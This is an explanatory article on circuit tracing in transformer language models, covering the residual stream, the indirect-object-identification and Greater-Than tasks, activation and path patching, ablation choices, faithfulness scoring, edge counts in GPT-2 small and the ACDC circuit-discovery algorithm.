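# Circuit tracing in transformers: finding the computation behind a behaviour

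## What is a circuit, and what does tracing one involve?

Circuit tracing is a set of methods for finding which parts of a neural network produce a particular behaviour and how those parts pass information to each other. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, define as the study of a network's inner computations to translate them into algorithms that people can understand. This work is usually compared to recovering readable source code from a compiled program. Training produces a network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, but no description of what they do. Even GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model on which researchers developed much of the method, has about 124 million weights, and it is tiny by present standards.

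A circuit is, roughly, the small part of a transformer that carries out the computation for one behaviour. To define it exactly, we need names for the parts of the network and a way to measure a behaviour.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and predicts the next token. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026), which rebuilds GPT-2 small from scratch, gives the size of that model's vocabulary as 50,257 tokens.

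The model begins by looking up an embedding for each token: a vector, or list of numbers, that represents it. In GPT-2 small the vector has 768 entries. The embedding then passes through a stack of layers, 12 in this model, and each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. There is one such stream for every token position in the prompt. At a given position, the stream after layer *l* is

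h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l)

where a(l) is the output of the layer's attention heads and f(l) the output of its MLP. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and a later component has access to an earlier one's work only through what the earlier one added.

Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, with the weights summing to one. It extracts some information from the stream at each of these positions, takes the weighted sum, and adds the result to the current position's stream. A head at the last word of a sentence can therefore bring in a name from near the beginning; researchers say that the head "attends to" the name. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each layer, 144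 in all. Heads in the same layer run independently, and their outputs are added together.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward block) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to produce its output. The intermediate numbers are the values of its neurons. "Activation" is a broader term for any intermediate value a model computes while processing a prompt.

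After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the final position's vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves them unchanged, and a token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable.

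Since the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, the logits are also a sum, with one term for each head, each MLP and the original embedding. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full decomposition. A rescaling step called layer normalisation complicates it, but that step is linear too if the scale is held fixed. Much of circuit tracing relies on this additivity, because it allows a researcher to change one component's contribution and leave the others as they were.

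### The running example

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) wanted to study a linguistically meaningful behaviour that a simple rule could describe. They chose indirect object identification (IOI). The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should continue with "Mary". The rule is to give the name that is not the subject of the last clause.

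They measured the behaviour by subtracting the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right one. This number, the logit difference, is the metric of the task. Over 100,000 prompts, built from 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, because many other words can follow "gave a drink to".

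The logit difference ignores those other words, which is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) prefer it to other metrics in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A component that raises the logits of both names equally doesn't help the model choose between them, and it leaves the logit difference unchanged. The metric is also close to linear in the residual stream, so contributions add. Probabilities are less suitable because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. However, the logit difference also rises when an intervention only lowers the wrong answer's logit, so Heimersheim and Nanda advise looking at the two logits separately as well.

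To isolate a behaviour, researchers need a pair of prompts as well as a metric. The clean prompt elicits the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt differs from it as little as possible but does not elicit the behaviour. The pair is needed because the model does many things at once with the IOI prompt, such as detecting that the text is English and that a recipient is due, and most of them have nothing to do with choosing between Mary and John. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) corrupts the IOI prompt by replacing the repeated name with a third one: "When Mary and John went to the store, Sally gave a drink to". Neither Mary nor John now appears twice, and the logit difference between them drops to around zero.

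Any difference inside the model between these two runs relates to the repetition of the name. The comparison therefore leaves out components that respond only to what the prompts share, such as the general expectation of a name. The choice of corrupted prompt affects which components the comparison finds. If the second "John" had been replaced with "Mary" instead of "Sally", the right answer would have changed to "John", and the comparison would have picked out the components that represent which name is the indirect object and where it appears. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) say in *MIB*, a benchmark for circuit-finding methods, that the corrupted input largely defines the task. Two published "IOI circuits" may therefore be circuits for slightly different tasks.

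### Patching, ablation and the circuit

With a pair of prompts in hand, one can test a component directly. The technique is activation patching, and Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, set it out as three runs of the model:

1. Run the clean prompt and store the activations.
2. Run the corrupted prompt and store those too.
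3. Run one of the prompts again, but overwrite the activation under test with its stored value from the other run. Let the model recompute everything downstream, and read off the metric.

Suppose the logit difference on the clean Mary-and-John prompt is 4. A researcher replaces the output of one attention head at the last token with that head's output on the Sally prompt, and the difference falls to 3. The head was therefore carrying information about the repeated name that raised the logit difference. If the difference had not changed, the result would be harder to interpret, because the head might be irrelevant or another component might have made up for the loss. The researcher can also do the reverse, putting a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether it is enough to restore the behaviour.

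Ablation means removing the information that a component carries. One method patches in the component's value from a corrupted prompt, while others substitute zero or an average. The choice of method can change the result. Earlier papers often call ablation "knockout".

A circuit is a subgraph of a model's computational graph that reproduces the model's behaviour on a task when the rest of the graph is ablated. The graph's nodes are components such as heads and MLPs, and a directed edge runs from one component to a later one whose input includes the first one's output. Wang and colleagues' circuit for IOI contains 26 attention heads. They counted a head separately at each token position, and by that count the circuit includes 1.1% of the possible pairs of head and token position.

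Researchers differ over what else the definition should require. Hanna and colleagues ask for the *minimal* faithful subgraph. Heimersheim and Nanda observe that researchers usually test only whether their collection of components suffices, and don't claim that it is the smallest. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) use a deliberately operational definition, a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance. They accept that the result will depend on the graph, the selection method and the test. The looser definition fits practice better because, with tens of thousands of edges to choose from, nobody can try every subgraph to show that no smaller one would suffice.

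### Measuring faithfulness

"Reproduces the behaviour" is a matter of degree, and the standard measure of it is faithfulness. To test a circuit, Hanna and colleagues run the model on the clean prompt but give every edge outside the circuit the value it has on the corrupted prompt. If the circuit contained all the edges, this would be an ordinary clean run. If it contained none, it would amount to a corrupted run. These two extremes fix the ends of the scale:

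faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

Here m is the circuit's score on the metric, and b and b′ are the full model's scores on clean and corrupted prompts. With the Sally corruption, b is about 4 and b′ is about 0. If the logit difference is still 3.4 with everything outside the circuit ablated, faithfulness is about (3.4 − 0) / (4 − 0) = 0.85, which means the circuit preserves about 85% of the gap between the full model's clean and corrupted scores.

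Because the score is based on logits, the loss in probability can look quite different. At a logit difference of 4, "Mary" is about 55 times as probable as "John"; at 3.4, it is about 30 times as probable. The circuit still strongly favours the right answer, but the probability ratio has fallen by nearly half. A circuit can also score above 1. Some heads in GPT-2 small make the right name less likely, so a subgraph that leaves them out can score higher than the full model without describing it better.

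The 0.85 in the example is a common target. Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits that recover at least 85% of performance with 1–2% of the edges, and *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) still uses 85% as the minimum for calling a subgraph a circuit, though it reports circuit sizes at several targets. The number has no special mathematical significance. A larger subgraph will generally score higher, so a faithfulness score means little without the circuit's size. Heimersheim and Nanda would be more impressed by 80% of the performance from 1% of the components than by 90% from 10%. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at a range of circuit sizes instead of picking a threshold.

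### The workflow

By 2023 several groups had found circuits by hand, all following much the same procedure. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes that procedure. One of its examples is the Greater-Than task, which Hanna, Liu and Variengien had studied earlier that year. Given "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", GPT-2 small continues with a two-digit number above 17.

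The researcher first chooses a behaviour, a dataset of prompts that elicit it, and a metric. For Greater-Than, the metric is the total probability of the valid end years minus that of the invalid ones, and the corrupted prompts have a start year ending in "01", which rules out almost no end years. The model must perform the behaviour well. In Mueller and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 small answered 92% of IOI prompts correctly but only 6% of a set of easy multiple-choice questions, so there is hardly a mechanism to look for on the multiple-choice task. Writing the prompt pairs is laborious. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) say this is why circuit discovery has largely been confined to a few canonical tasks.

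The researcher also chooses how large to make the nodes. Using whole attention heads and MLPs as nodes gives a coarse graph. A finer graph might have a node for every neuron, or a separate node for each component at each token position. Finer nodes allow a more detailed explanation but create many more edges to test.

The third step is to remove the parts of the model that the behaviour does not depend on. The researcher starts at the output, patches the edges that enter each node, discards those that barely affect the metric, and then repeats this for the nodes that the remaining edges come from. Conmy and colleagues automated this step. On the Greater-Than task, their algorithm kept 68 of the roughly 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and earlier manual work had already identified all 68.

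Researchers then interpret what is left by forming a hypothesis about what each node does and testing it. In the Greater-Than circuit, for example, early components respond to the "17" in the start year, and later ones raise the logits of larger numbers. Researchers often repeat the process with a different dataset or node size. Rai and colleagues add an explicit evaluation at the end, with faithfulness as one of the criteria.

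### What a circuit is good for

A person can examine 68 edges one at a time to ask what each does, but 32,000 are too many. Wang and colleagues summarised their IOI circuit as a short procedure: find the names in the sentence, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

Such a description also lets researchers predict the effects of interventions. If certain heads detect the repeated name, ablating them should weaken the preference for "Mary" without affecting the model's grammar. Engineers would like to use such predictions to change models deliberately, and Seth and colleagues list pruning, editing, steering and selective fine-tuning among the applications. Both the predictions and the applications depend on the circuit's faithfulness. Hanna and colleagues say that faithfulness is the justification for studying the circuit in place of the model, and that an unfaithful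 circuit can lead to wrong conclusions about the whole model.

Even a carefully traced circuit can lead to wrong predictions. When Wang and colleagues ablated the heads that copy the right name to the output, they expected performance to drop sharply, but other heads that are normally not involved in the task partly replaced them. Such compensation is usually incomplete. Heimersheim and Nanda cite *The Hydra Effect* (2023), in which McGrath and colleagues found that it restored about 70% of the lost contribution. At that level, a patching experiment still detects the ablated component but greatly understates its importance.

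## How is a transformer unrolled into a graph?

A transformer's code keeps one running sum for each token position. Once a component has added its output, the sum can't be separated back into each component's contribution, so the edges of a computational graph don't appear in the code. Researchers get the edges by rewriting the sum to keep every contribution separate, which they call unrolling the residual stream.

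### From one layer to the whole model

Layer *l* updates the residual stream to h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + f(l), where a(l) is the summed output of its attention heads and f(l) is the output of its MLP. The heads run first, so each head's input is h(l−1) and the MLP's input is h(l−1) + a(l).

Before the first layer, the stream is just the embedding, e. The first layer turns it into e + a(1) + f(1), which is the input to the heads of layer 2. Substituting this into the update for layer 2 gives

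h(2) = e + a(1) + f(1) + a(2) + f(2)

and so on up the stack. Each a(l) is itself a sum over the heads of its layer. In GPT-2 small, the input to a head in the last layer is therefore a sum of 144 terms: the embedding, 132 heads and 11 MLPs.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for turning such sums into edges. Wherever the model computes f(a + b), one edge runs from a to f and another from b to f. The paper's example is a model with one layer, two heads and an MLP. Each head has one incoming edge, from the embedding. The MLP has three, from the embedding and both heads, and the output has four, from those three and the MLP. Cutting the edge from the MLP to the output removes the MLP's term from the final sum and leaves the other three.

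In a deeper model, this rule links distant layers directly. A head in layer 2 has an edge to a head in layer 11 because the earlier head's output is still one of the terms in the sum that the later head takes as input. Elhage and colleagues describe such a link by multiplying the earlier component's output matrix by the later one's input matrix. They call the product "virtual weights" because the model never stores it.

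Many of these edges carry almost nothing. A head in GPT-2 small works with only 64 dimensions of the 768-dimensional residual stream, so two heads can easily use separate parts of it and hardly interact. Elhage and colleagues also found hints that some heads and neurons erase earlier outputs by adding their negatives. Two edges could then each bring a large vector into a later node, even though the vectors cancel.

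Long edges, which skip at least one layer, are common in the circuits that researchers find. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that they make up 62.2% of circuit edges in the language model Pythia-70m and 88.7% in the larger Pythia-410m. But most pairs of layers in these models are at least two apart, about 67% in Pythia-70m, which has 6 layers, and about 92% in Pythia-410m, which has 24. The results therefore don't show that circuits favour long edges.

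### Where a head attends and what it moves

The sum enters a head in three places. The head multiplies the stream x at each position by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to produce a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position *i* with the key at each position *j* up to *i*, and softmax turns the resulting scores into attention weights A(i, j). The head then takes the weighted sum of the values and multiplies it by a fourth matrix, W_O. Leaving out a scaling constant:

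score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j)

output(i) = Σ_j A(i, j) W_O W_V x_j

Elhage and colleagues point out that the four matrices always act in pairs. W_Q and W_K determine where the head attends, and W_V and W_O determine what it moves from there. Elhage and colleagues call the first pair the query-key circuit and the second the output-value circuit, a narrower use of "circuit" than the usual one. It makes sense to study the two separately because a head's output is a linear function of the stream once the attention weights are fixed. This can be done by recording the attention weights on one run of the model and forcing them to the same values on a second. In a model without MLPs, the logits are then a linear function of the tokens.

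The split is most useful when one head feeds another. Elhage and colleagues' main example is the induction head, which they found in two-layer models without MLPs. In the text "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", "Durs" and "ley" are separate tokens. A head in layer 1 attends to the previous token, so at the position of "ley" it adds the information that "Durs" came just before. At the final "Durs", the query of the induction head in layer 2 matches keys containing that information, so the head attends to "ley" and copies it, which raises the logit of "ley" as the next token.

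The layer 1 head matters here because it changes the induction head's key, but it doesn't affect what the induction head copies. A single edge between the two heads would hide this difference, so the standard graph gives each head separate query, key and value inputs and draws an edge from every earlier component to each input.

### Counting the edges of GPT-2 small

A layer of GPT-2 small has 13 components, 12 heads and an MLP. If there are *i* layers before a head, each of its inputs has 13i + 1 incoming edges, where the 1 is for the embedding. Adding this up over the 12 layers, with *i* running from 0 to 11, gives

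13 × (0 + 1 + … + 11) + 12 = 13 × 66 + 12 = 870

There are 12 heads in each layer and three inputs to each head, so the number of edges into heads is

870 × 12 × 3 = 31,320

An MLP also has edges from the 12 heads in its own layer, which makes 13i + 13:

13 × 66 + 12 × 13 = 858 + 156 = 1,014

The output has an edge from every component and from the embedding:

12 × 13 + 1 = 157

The total is 31,320 + 1,014 + 157 = 32,491. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) groups the edges differently but gets the same total. Other papers' totals can differ slightly. For example, Conmy and colleagues treat the query, key and value as separate nodes and connect them to the head's output with extra edges. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* omits those edges because cutting them amounts to ablating the whole head.

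About 96% of the edges lead into heads, and their number also grows fastest as the model gets larger. In *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026) derive the edge count for any number of layers and heads. Doubling both gives the graph roughly 16 times as many edges.

They also tested whether a search needs all these edges. In HuBERT, a speech model, their method found circuits that classified vowels with 89% accuracy. When they removed the edges into queries, keys and values from all but the nearest layers before searching, accuracy was still 85%. Also removing the long edges into MLPs reduced accuracy to 42%. Wei and colleagues report that dropping the long edges into heads was also the best compromise between memory and accuracy in GPT-2 and a Llama model.

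### Direct effects, indirect effects and paths

Consider a model with two layers, one head in each and no MLPs, and for simplicity give each head a single input. Call the heads A and B. The output is

e + A(e) + B(e + A(e))

Head A affects the logit difference directly, through its own output, and indirectly, by changing the input to head B. Suppose that ablating A lowers the logit difference by 3, but by only 1 if B's output is held at its original value. A's direct effect is then 1, and the other 2 come through B. Measuring only A's direct contribution to the logits would miss two thirds of its effect.

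Whether an effect is direct depends on which components are nodes in the graph. Wang and colleagues measure a head's direct effect on the logits by changing its output while holding the other heads at their original values, but they let the MLPs recompute. An effect that passes through a later MLP is therefore direct by their definition, though it would be indirect in a graph where MLPs are nodes.

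A path is a chain of edges from the embedding to the output. The small model has six edges and four paths:

- e → output
- e → A → output
- e → B → output
- e → A → B → output

A third layer with one head would bring the number of edges to 10 but double the number of paths to eight, because every existing path could either pass through the new head or bypass it. In GPT-2 small, each layer multiplies the number of paths by 74, because the 36 head inputs multiply it by 37 and the MLP then doubles it. Twelve layers give 74¹² (about 2.7 × 10²²) paths on a graph of only 32,491 edges.

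Writing out the paths is still practical for small models without MLPs. Elhage and colleagues do this by freezing the attention weights and multiplying out the layers, which they call path expansion. With 12 heads in each of two layers, the expansion has one term for the direct path from embedding to output, 24 for the paths through one head, and 144 for the paths through two. Each term is a linear map from tokens to logits that a researcher can examine separately.

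They call a two-head term a virtual attention head, since it has its own attention pattern. For instance, if two heads each attend to the previous token, together they move information from two tokens back. In the two-layer model they tested, removing all the virtual heads made little difference to the loss, though they expected such heads to matter more in larger models. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2023) cites earlier work on residual networks in which a few fairly short paths often produced most of the effect.

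This expansion does not work for MLPs. An MLP's input is a sum, but its output is not a sum of separate responses to each term, so cutting two incoming edges together can have a very different effect from the sum of the effects of cutting each alone. Researchers can still test a chosen path by experiment. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues copy parts of the graph until every path has its own copy of the input, then change the input to only some of the paths.

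Hanna, Liu and Variengien used such tests in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023). To find out whether MLP 10 contributes directly to the logits, they patched only the direct path from it to the logits, so a change in the output could not be due to MLP 11. There are far too many paths to test them all this way, but testing 32,491 edges is manageable.

### Why layer normalisation spoils the sum

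All the sums above leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the stream before each layer's heads, before each MLP and before the unembedding. For a vector x it computes

LN(x) = γ (x − μ) / σ + β

where μ is the mean of the vector's entries, σ is their standard deviation, and γ and β are learned. Elhage and colleagues show that everything except the division by σ can be merged into the neighbouring weights. The division is the difficulty, since σ depends on the whole stream.

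Suppose the stream has mean zero and is the sum of two perpendicular contributions with lengths 3 and 4. Its length is then 5. Normalisation divides by that length, up to a constant, so the first contribution shrinks from 3 to 0.6. If a researcher ablates the second contribution, the stream's length falls to 3 and the first contribution is normalised to 1 instead of 0.6. Cutting one edge into a node therefore changes the size of what arrives through all the others. Contributions that pass through different layers are also hard to compare, because each layer rescales by a different amount.

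The usual remedy is to freeze σ at its value from the original run. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this in GPT-2 small in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*. They subtracted each head's output from the final stream and compared the true change in the correct token's logit with the change estimated using the frozen σ. The average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect.

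They then replaced σ with a constant throughout the model, one normalisation step at a time, fine-tuning as they went. The error fell to zero. The loss on web text was 3.08, compared with 3.01 for a copy that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its normalisation.

An average error of 49% is a serious problem for anyone who treats each head's frozen contribution as its effect on the logits. It is less of a problem for the graph itself, because if normalisation counts as part of the node that receives the sum, the node's input is still exactly the sum of its incoming edges.

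### Choosing the size of the nodes

The same unrolling works for larger or smaller components. The table gives the resulting number of edges in GPT-2 small. The count with token positions is an average over IOI prompts, taken from *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025). The other counts follow from the architecture.

| Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|
| Whole attention layers and MLPs | 325 |
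| Heads and MLPs, with one shared input for all heads in a layer | 2,041 |
| Heads and MLPs, with separate query, key and value inputs | 32,491 |
| The same, copied for each token position | about 593,000 |
| MLP neurons (edges between neurons only) | about 623 million |

With whole layers as nodes, a researcher can test every edge individually. But the 12 heads of a layer may do unrelated or even opposite things, and a layer node shows only their sum. A researcher can assign roles to separate heads much more easily. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses a graph of GPT-2 small with 2,041 edges, the number in the second row. This keeps the search small but doesn't show which head in a layer an edge leads to. Even with edges counted this coarsely, the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B has 22 times as many.

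A head may still do several jobs at once. To separate them, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) divides each edge into 64 directions, which turns a graph of 10,296 edges into one with 658,944 edge-direction pairs.

Neuron nodes split each MLP into its 3,072 neurons instead of treating it as a single block, but Elhage and colleagues had limited success in finding neurons they could interpret individually. Learned features are usually easier to label, but they require training first and only approximate the original computation.

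Searching over nodes instead of edges is one way to make small nodes practical, because the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) prunes nodes of several sizes at once and needs only 55,465 extra trainable parameters for GPT-2 small. However, a node search does not identify which connections between the surviving nodes matter.

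Giving each token position its own copy of the nodes shows where in the prompt a component matters. Without the copies, an edge is in the circuit at every position or at none, and the graph doesn't show how heads move information between tokens. Haklay and colleagues add edges between positions, so their graph can show a head moving information from one particular word to another. They also find that ignoring position distorts edge scores, because effects with opposite signs at different positions can cancel.

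The graph then grows with the length of the prompt, and it has about 25.7 million edges for Llama-3-8B on IOI prompts. Averaging over prompts also requires their positions to match, which is difficult when "war" in one prompt takes the place of "Black Plague" in another. Haklay and colleagues therefore divide every prompt into labelled spans, such as the subject or the start year, and treat each span as one position. They had a language model write and apply the labels, and the resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from hand-made labels.

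## How is a single edge tested by intervention?

To test an edge, a researcher changes what one component passes to one other component and leaves every other connection alone. The receiver's input is a sum, so this takes one subtraction and one addition. If the sender outputs z on the clean prompt and z′ on the corrupted one, the receiver's new input is

(clean input) − z + z′

Every other component that takes the sender's output still gets z. The model then recomputes the receiver and everything after it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, defines the score of the edge from component *i* to component *j* as the resulting loss in the metric M:

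s(i → j) = M(clean run) − M(clean run with i → j corrupted)

The earlier model with two heads, A and B, outputs e + A(e) + B(e + A(e)). Let e′ be the embedding of the corrupted prompt. Corrupting the edge from A to the output gives e + A(e′) + B(e + A(e)). Corrupting the edge from A to B gives e + A(e) + B(e + A(e′)). The scores of these two edges are A's direct and indirect effects, which were 1 and 2 in the earlier example.

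### Path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced this kind of test under the name "path patching". To measure how one head affects a receiver, they ran the model four times:

1. Run the IOI prompt and store the activations.
2. Run a prompt with three unrelated names and store those activations too.
3. Run the IOI prompt again, with the sending head's output taken from the second run and every other head frozen at its value from the first. Record the receiver's input.
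4. Run the IOI prompt once more, overwrite only the receiver's input with the recorded one, and read off the logit difference.

The third run recomputes the MLPs, so the measured effect can pass through them. Wang and colleagues still count this as a direct effect. If the graph also has MLPs as nodes, the researcher freezes them too in order to test a single edge.

Wang and colleagues used path patching to trace the IOI circuit backwards from the logits. The logit difference fell most when they patched the direct path to the logits from each of three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from zero). These "name movers" attend to "Mary" and copy it. Patching two other heads raised the logit difference, so these "negative name movers" normally reduce it. The researchers then found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that affect the name movers' queries, turning their attention away from "John". The values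 of those four heads depended on earlier heads that detect the repeated name.

In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues extended the test to any set of paths at once. They used a two-layer model to test the standard account of induction heads, in which a previous-token head supplies the key and the query and value come straight from the tokens. Those paths alone explained 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the loss, so the connections in the standard account were real but left out most of what the heads did on ordinary text. Adding paths in several rounds raised the share explained to 73.5%.

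### What to put in place of the clean value

The replacement value z′ does not have to come from the corrupted prompt. The simplest alternative is to set it to zero (zero ablation), but zero is an arbitrary choice. Wang and colleagues point out that later components may rely on a head's average output as a constant, and they found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

Wang and colleagues used averages instead, so they had to choose which prompts to average over. Every IOI prompt repeats a name, so a head's average over these prompts still carries the information that some name is repeated. To remove that information, they averaged over prompts with three different names. They averaged separately for each sentence template to preserve the grammar.

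Another method adds random noise to the embeddings of the prompt. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared this with using a corrupted prompt, on text such as "The organization estimates that 40-", which GPT-2 small continues with a number 88.1% of the time. The rate fell to 82.5% when they gave one head in layer 5 a noisy input, but was 88.0% when the head's input came from the same prompt with a different number. They suggest that the head helps the model recognise that the token before the hyphen is a number. Noise disrupts this recognition even though changing the number doesn't, so it would mislead a researcher who wants to know which heads use the *value* of the number.

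In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson distinguish two ways that replacing a component's output does damage. Deletion removes what the output conveyed about the prompt. Spoofing inserts false or inconsistent information, which can make later components behave as they never did in training. Only the damage from deletion measures the component's importance. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the output with a learned constant, chosen to keep the model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones. No other replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average, because its expected loss is an average of the losses from different constants, which can't be lower than the loss from the best constant.

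The table compares methods of ablating the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small, one at a time, on IOI prompts. For the median component, it gives the loss under the learned constant as a share of the loss under each other method. It also shows how closely each method's ranking of the components agrees with the ranking from corrupted prompts.

| Replacement | Learned constant's loss as a share of this method's | Rank correlation with corrupted prompts |
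|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Value from a random IOI prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Corrupted prompt | 88.9% | 1 |
| Learned constant | 100% | 0.907 |

By this measure, spoofing accounts for about eight ninths of the damage from zero ablation. Corrupted prompts give results close to those of the learned constant, which supports using them for single components. The gap widens when many edges are ablated together. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the loss was 32% lower with learned constants than with corrupted prompts.

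A learned constant, like the IOI average that Wang and colleagues rejected, can carry information that all the prompts share, so a component that conveys only "some name is repeated" may look unimportant. Learned constants are also impractical for testing edges one after another, because the best constants depend on which other edges are missing and would need retraining at each step.

### Corrupting a clean run or restoring a corrupted one

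Noising, the method described so far, starts from a clean run and corrupts one connection. Denoising starts from a corrupted run and restores one clean value. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two are not symmetric, because noising tests whether a value is necessary to keep the behaviour, while denoising tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back.

One example is an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. Noising the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the completion, so noising finds the whole circuit. Denoising only the head doesn't restore the completion, because the neuron still doesn't receive "Peace". Denoising only the neuron does, because its clean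 value already reflects the earlier parts of the circuit.

Denoising and noising differ in the same way when applied to edges. In this example, restoring two edges is enough to recover the completion, the one from "Nobel" to the head and the one from "Peace" to the neuron, because everything downstream then recomputes correctly. If everything else is corrupted instead, the edge from the head to the neuron must also stay clean to keep the completion. Denoising can therefore succeed by restoring only a cross-section of the circuit, while noising requires the whole circuit to stay clean.

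It is easy to overstate claims that an edge is "necessary" or "sufficient". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) warns that a successful patch doesn't prove the patched components are the only mechanism, since other pathways might produce the same behaviour. It recommends testing in both directions, noising and denoising, but most automated methods use only noising.

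### ACDC

Conmy and colleagues turned the repeated testing of edges into an algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It takes a graph G, a set of clean and corrupted prompts, and a threshold τ, and works as follows:

1. Let H be a copy of the full graph G.
2. Sort the nodes from output to input, so that a node's turn comes only after every node it feeds into.
3. Take the next node *v* and one of its incoming edges, *w* → *v*. Remove the edge provisionally to get H_new.
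4. Run the model on the clean prompts, with every edge missing from H_new carrying its value from the corrupted prompt.
5. If D(G‖H_new) − D(G‖H) < τ, remove the edge for good. Otherwise put it back.
6. Repeat for the node's other incoming edges, then for the remaining nodes, and return H.

D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the subgraph's next-token probabilities q are from the full model's probabilities p:

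D(G‖H) = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t))

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and the algorithm averages the result over the prompts. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

Suppose τ is 0.05 and the current subgraph has a divergence of 0.20. If removing the next edge raises the divergence to 0.23, the algorithm removes it. The algorithm then compares the next removal with 0.23, and if that removal would raise the divergence to 0.29, it keeps the edge. An edge's score depends on which edges the algorithm has already removed, unlike s(i → j), which always starts from the full model. Many removals that each raise the divergence by just under τ can add up to a large increase. Once a node has lost all its outgoing edges, the algorithm also removes its incoming edges because they no longer affect the output.

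Conmy and colleagues chose KL divergence because a subgraph can score higher than the full model on a task metric such as the logit difference. In an early version that maximised this difference on IOI, the subgraph's value varied between 1.5 and 5.0 within a single run. KL divergence penalises any departure from the full model's predictions, whether it helps or harms the task. However, it also counts changes unrelated to the behaviour under study.

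### What ACDC recovered

In 2023, ACDC kept 68 edges for the Greater-Than task. Manual work had already found all of these edges, and they include all five types of component in the manual circuit. But Conmy and colleagues' version of that circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC recovered only about a quarter of its connections.

On IOI, one ACDC run kept nine heads, which were enough to do the task. All nine are among the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' manual circuit, but the run missed the negative name movers. With a much lower threshold, ACDC kept 443 edges and included the negative name movers, along with several heads that are not in the manual circuit.

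To compare settings, Conmy and colleagues varied the threshold and checked the kept edges against the known circuits. They summarised each setting by the area under a curve that plots correctly kept edges against wrongly kept ones. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores about 0.5. In the "Docstring" task, a small model completes Python documentation. The last two rows are tiny transformers that the tool tracr compiled from a known program. For these, the researchers used a distance between outputs as the metric.

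| Task | KL divergence, corrupted prompts | Task metric, corrupted prompts | KL divergence, zeros | Task metric, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.589 | 0.539 | 0.447 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.461 | 0.701 | 0.491 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.972 | 0.906 | 0.929 |
| tracr: proportion of x's | – | 0.679 | – | 1.000 |
| tracr: reverse a list | – | 0.200 | – | 1.000 |

No single setting works for every task. Replacing activations with zeros recovers both tracr circuits perfectly, but on IOI it does roughly as well as guessing. The task metric does badly on Greater-Than when judged over the full range of thresholds, yet the 68-edge circuit came from a run with that metric at one particular threshold. Someone studying a new behaviour has no known circuit to help them choose a setting. The reference circuits for the language models are uncertain too, since people compiled them by hand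 and may have missed edges or included unnecessary ones. Only the tracr circuits are known for certain, and ACDC failed on those unless it used zeros.

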